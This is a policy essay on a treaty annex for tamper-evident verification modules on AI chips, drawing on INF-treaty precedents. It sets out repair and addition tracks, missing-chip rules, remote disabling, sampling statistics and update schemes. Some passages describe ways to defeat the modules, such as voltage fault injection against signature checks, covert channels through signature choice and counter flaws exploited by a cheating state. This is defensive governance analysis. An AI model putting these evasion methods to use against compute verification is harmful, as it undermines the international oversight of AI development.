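Under the INF memorandum, the inspected party chose one neutron detector out of three. AI verification modules should be cheap, so the parties could afford a larger sample. MacArthur and colleagues also propose giving each party a "gold copy" built to the agreed design, for comparison, and keeping the remaining copies under joint seal as spares. One of their design principles is that equipment should store nothing sensitive once the power is off. A module that holds only a count and its signing keys could meet that condition, provided the parties cancel the keys when they remove the module. The inspecting party could then take used modules home, which it could not do with a detector that had measured a warhead.

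> A party may replace a listed part that has failed or become insecure if the new part does the same job within the same limits. The other parties have 60 days to examine the new part. A party that objects must name a new capability or a failed test, and the old part stays in use until the parties settle the objection.

> A proposal to add a function must name the obligation it checks, describe a violation that the current list would miss, and identify every new part. It may not include repairs. After at least 180 days, each party must approve the whole list again. New parts must be on their own removable board, and the function ends after three years unless every party renews it.

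Separate rules for repairs and additions prevent package deals, and the vote on the whole list is meant to prevent requirement creep. Requiring a removable board for a new function shows the function's full cost, because it cannot share parts already on the module. The board also makes expiry practical, because technicians can pull it out. Sharing parts would be cheaper, and engineers would probably complain about the board requirement more than any other clause.

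The expiry date applies only to functions added to the original three. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement, and notes its 15-year term, five-year extension and right of withdrawal at six months' notice. When START expired, all its inspections stopped. Under the arrangement here, if the parties fail to renew an added function, the hardware loses only that function and keeps the original three.

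> A chip that stops reporting counts as running at full capacity on an undeclared job until inspectors have seen it.

When the automatic measuring equipment at an INF monitoring post failed, inspectors measured vehicles by hand. The AI annex similarly falls back on a visit, but it reverses another INF rule. If INF inspectors visiting a base could not weigh or measure a container because their own equipment had failed through no fault of the inspected party, that party did not have to prove by other means that the container held no banned missile. Those inspectors took their equipment home, but a module stays in the inspected party's building for years, so a rule that excused failures would reward anyone who broke the module.

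### Replacing a broken signature

If mathematicians found a way to forge signatures made with RSA, a widely used method, a party could move chips to a secret site and send false reports that appear to come from those chips.

The module signs every report twice, using methods that rest on different mathematics. If someone breaks RSA, one of the two methods, inspectors can rely on the other signature and reporting continues. A break in the second method would then leave the parties with no reliable signatures, so one of them proposes a new method on the repair track. The others receive the drawings and samples and have 60 days to look for an added capability, and any of them can block the repair by naming one.

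An objection to replacing RSA with ML-DSA, which the US government standardised in 2024 to resist quantum computers, could be justified. ML-DSA lets a signer produce many valid signatures for one message, and a doctored module could send hidden information through its choice of signature. The replacement would therefore loosen a limit, and the proposal would move to the slower addition track even though everyone wanted a repair. The parties would do better to look for a method that allows only one valid signature per message, or to choose a spare method before they signed the treaty.

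Once the parties agree, technicians have to swap the modules. If each swap takes 15 minutes, 50 technicians working eight hours a day would need about 63 days to replace 100,000 modules, plus the time to manufacture them. A software update might take an afternoon. The second signature makes the wait tolerable, but it requires another circuit in every module from the start.

### Finding missing chips

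Next, 5,000 of one party's registered chips stop reporting. The party says it lost them in a warehouse fire, and another party asks for a location check.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the series on programmable modules, calls this the "missing chips problem" and notes that a government could make chips disappear and have a plausible excuse. It suggests denying operating licences to the missing chips, so that an owner would gain nothing from hiding them.

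The location check needs no new parts in the module. The inspected party would only have to forward each answer immediately instead of a day later, and the other parties would set up servers to time the answers. The rule about loosening limits puts this change on the addition track, even though an official could easily present it as an adjustment to the reporting schedule. That track requires 180 days of examination and gives every party a veto, including the one whose chips are missing.

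The proposal also has to describe a violation that the present list would miss. A location check, which works by timing each chip's answers, would catch chips at a secret site that keep reporting through a cable to the declared one. It would not find a missing chip, which sends no answers to time. If the other parties suspect that chips are reporting from a secret site, they have a reasonable case for the check. They could ask for a yes-or-no answer on whether each chip is within 1,000 kilometres of its declared site. The check would end after three years, and the inspected party would then go back to waiting a day.

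In the meantime, the silent chips count as fully used. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, 5,000 of them would reach the treaty's cap in 231 days. The party has that long to show inspectors the chips or their burnt remains before the others may treat it as having broken the cap. With 20,000 missing chips, it would have 58 days. Inspectors can also visit the other declared sites and count the chips there. None of these measures would find a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI, a research institute, could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. Any treaty would therefore start with many chips that had never been on its register.

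### Remote disabling after a violation

Inspectors then discover that a party has completed an illegal training run. The other parties want to be able to switch off its chips from abroad.

Neither track allows remote disabling, because it checks no obligation and changes what the chip does. To add it, the parties would have to amend the treaty itself, and the violator could refuse. Baker and colleagues also advise caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

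An off-switch would also require a different enclosure. According to Petrie and Aarne, a module used only for verification needs an enclosure that shows whether someone has opened it, while a module that restricts future use needs one that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get round it.

In the meantime, the violator can cut the power while inspectors watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly requires that chips be powered off if nobody can verify their use, and that inspectors or other approved methods continually confirm that they stay off. If the violator refuses, the other parties can suspend their own restraint, stop selling it chips or impose sanctions.

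Supporters of remote disabling make a strong argument that the original treaty must include an off-switch if the parties want one, because a violator will never agree to it after the violation. The annex leaves it out because a fault or stolen key could use it to shut down a country's data centres, and because governments would probably examine a device more calmly if it could only report. This is a political judgement, and a government that expected frequent cheating could sensibly decide the opposite.

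### A repair that the cheat can block

The annex works badly if one party finds a flaw before the others do. Suppose its engineers learn that a pattern of short jobs makes the counter miss half of a chip's operations, and they secretly run such jobs on 50,000 chips. At 10^15 operations per chip per second, the uncounted half reaches the training cap in 46 days.

A year later, another party finds the same flaw and proposes a better counter on the repair track. The new counter takes more frequent readings, so the cheating party objects that it could reveal more about the work. The objection is specific and plausible, and it may be true. The old counter stays in use until the parties settle the objection. The modules keep reporting in the meantime, so the rule about silent chips does not apply.

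The 60-day examination would give a cheating party enough time for another illegal training run even if no one objected, and an objection would let it keep training for as long as it could prolong the dispute.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a harsher version of this case, in which the chips enforce rules that only a new signed update can change. A state that has escaped the rules could withhold its signature, leaving everyone else bound. The annex avoids this because its modules restrict nothing. The other parties could respond as soon as they understood what had happened, though they would still have lost the months before that.

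One remedy is to let inspectors measure the power use of an objecting party's data centres until the dispute ends. This would discourage stalling, but it would also burden a party that had found a real hidden feature in the proposed repair, and a rival could propose doubtful repairs just to get its inspectors in. The extra measurements are probably justified for the counter, where a flaw can hide an illegal run, but harder to justify for a faulty seal.

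### Where AI chips differ from inspection equipment

An INF escort could open a radio and see that it had parts for only one frequency, but a programmable chip can gain a function without any visible change. The best available safeguard is fixed logic with no update path, which also prevents one kind of attack. Petrie and Aarne describe a known attack in which the owner replaces a device's firmware, then disturbs the voltage at the exact moment the device checks the signature. An unprotected device may then accept the false program. A module that never accepts programs has no such check to attack, but whenever something goes wrong, its owners must spend months replacing modules by hand.

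Freezing the module's design does not stop the AI chip beside it from changing. Engineers may invent a number format or calculation method that the counter was not built to recognise. This was less of a problem for CargoScan, because the missile it measured stayed the same shape, at least until Russia produced a new one.

The scale is different too. One CargoScan stood at one gate, while a large country might need a million modules. Sampling copes with this better than one might expect. If 1 per cent of the modules are doctored, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, almost regardless of how many modules there are:

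1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

In a country with a million chips, 1 per cent of them (10,000 chips) running at 40 per cent of peak speed could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, slightly more than the cap. If only 1,000 modules are doctored, the sample of 300 has a 26 per cent chance of including one, but the affected chips could perform only about a tenth as many operations. A sample of 300 is therefore about right for this treaty. Raising the chance of catching the smaller fraud to 95 per cent would require sampling about 3,000 modules.

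However, that calculation assumes that examiners will recognise a doctored module. It also does not help if every module has the same flaw. A faulty design at Votkinsk would have affected one scanner, but a faulty module design could make the counts unreliable everywhere at once.

The problem is worse if one party makes all the modules, because its engineers could put the same hidden feature in every one. The module is separate from the AI chip, so making it does not require the most advanced factory. Each party could manufacture modules from the shared drawings, and technicians could mix the two supplies at random. Two independently designed counters would protect better against a shared mistake, but would double the work of examining them. Petrie and Aarne guess that an extra 1–2 per cent on the cost of a data centre would be acceptable in typical cases, and 5 per cent if regulations required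 the hardware. Two small boards per chip might fit within that, but paying engineers to examine them would add to the cost.

Another difference is speed. AI methods can change within months, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the hardware built in would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older chips in advanced AI development. Changing the designs would take one to four years, and the old generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful. Putting the module on a separate board avoids most of that wait, since Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one retrofitted version in less than two years. But the owner may find a separate board easier to disconnect from the chip, so the enclosure has to cover both.

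The parties can also leave fast-changing tasks to network equipment and inspectors. This requires more foreign access, which governments will resist most at their most sensitive sites. For such sites, the explanatory notes to the draft agreement on superintelligence suggest more automated verification and less physical access for foreign inspectors. That compromise is reasonable, but it would press negotiators to lengthen the function list for the data centres they worry about most.

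The comparison is perhaps weakest in what the equipment measures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms-control equipment takes physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. The annex avoids this problem by counting operations, which engineers can check. But an operation count reveals much less about a model's danger than a rocket motor's length reveals about a missile. As developers learn to do more with fewer operations, the count could become less useful each year, even if the module works perfectly.

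### The case for rules that update

Most researchers who have designed AI verification hardware would object to a module that nobody can update. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include general-purpose logic and a secure way to change it. Their design could require different approvers for different kinds of update, and an update could change the rules for accepting later ones. Under the annex, a change of that kind would need a new treaty.

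*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a scheme in which each new set of rules would need signatures from every member of a small group of major states or blocs, and would last for a limited time, for example three months. Once the rules expired, the chips would lock down or fall back to a restrictive basic set of rules unless their owners installed a newer version. If the states could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones.

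The expiring-updates proposal resembles the annex in giving every major state a veto over new rules. But under the annex only an added function expires and the original list stays, while under this proposal the whole rulebook expires unless somebody acts. Users therefore cannot ignore a repair, as they can with the fixed module. However, every few months governments can threaten to let the chips stop, so a majority must be able to extend the existing rules. Even then, with only three approvers, two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If a single signature were enough for an extension, one state could secretly keep its own chips on old, looser rules after agreeing to stricter ones.

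The same work considers a *ratchet*, under which rules could only become more permissive. This would reassure users who feared that governments would keep adding restrictions, and it is stricter than the annex, which makes additions difficult but possible. The drawback is that users could also refuse to repair security flaws. Writing limits on future rules into the chips is harder still, because the limits must be defined in terms a chip can compute, whereas a treaty can ban "unfair" rules and leave diplomats to argue over what that means.

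Others would give the job to an institution. The draft agreement on superintelligence lets its technical body approve further verification mechanisms without asking every government. That would have dealt with the broken signature faster than the annex, but an inspected party would be agreeing in advance to functions nobody had yet described. Ansari discusses a looser model based on the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty. This model could suit domestic rules, such as requiring cloud companies to know their customers. But for a device inside a rival's data centre, a government would probably want a veto, not just peer review.

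There is more agreement over enforcement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares chips that enforce rules with chips that only help states verify them, and concludes that verification alone would probably be more stable. Its model has two rival states. The agreement holds if neither would gain by breaking it first, which requires

W × (1 − D) × P < 1

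If winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement (W = 1.5) and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe for both sides (D = 0.1), cheating is worthwhile only if the first violator's chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided (P) is above 74 per cent. If winning is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 56 per cent.

The model's inputs are guesses, but it shows why a module that only reports may be enough. Chips that enforce rules limit every state, so a state that has secretly escaped those limits may build a long lead while the others work out how to remove them from their own chips. With modules that only report, the others can respond as soon as they detect the violation, which keeps P low.

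The annex's long review periods are also a weakness under the model, because P rises with every week that a violation stays hidden. The annex allows 60 days to examine a repair and at least 180 to consider a new function. Shorter periods would reduce a cheating party's head start but give engineers less time to find a hidden feature. For the counter alone, the parties could shorten the 60 days by preparing and certifying a second design in advance and keeping it under joint seal. They would pay for hardware they might never use, and the spare would help only if it did not have the same flaw.
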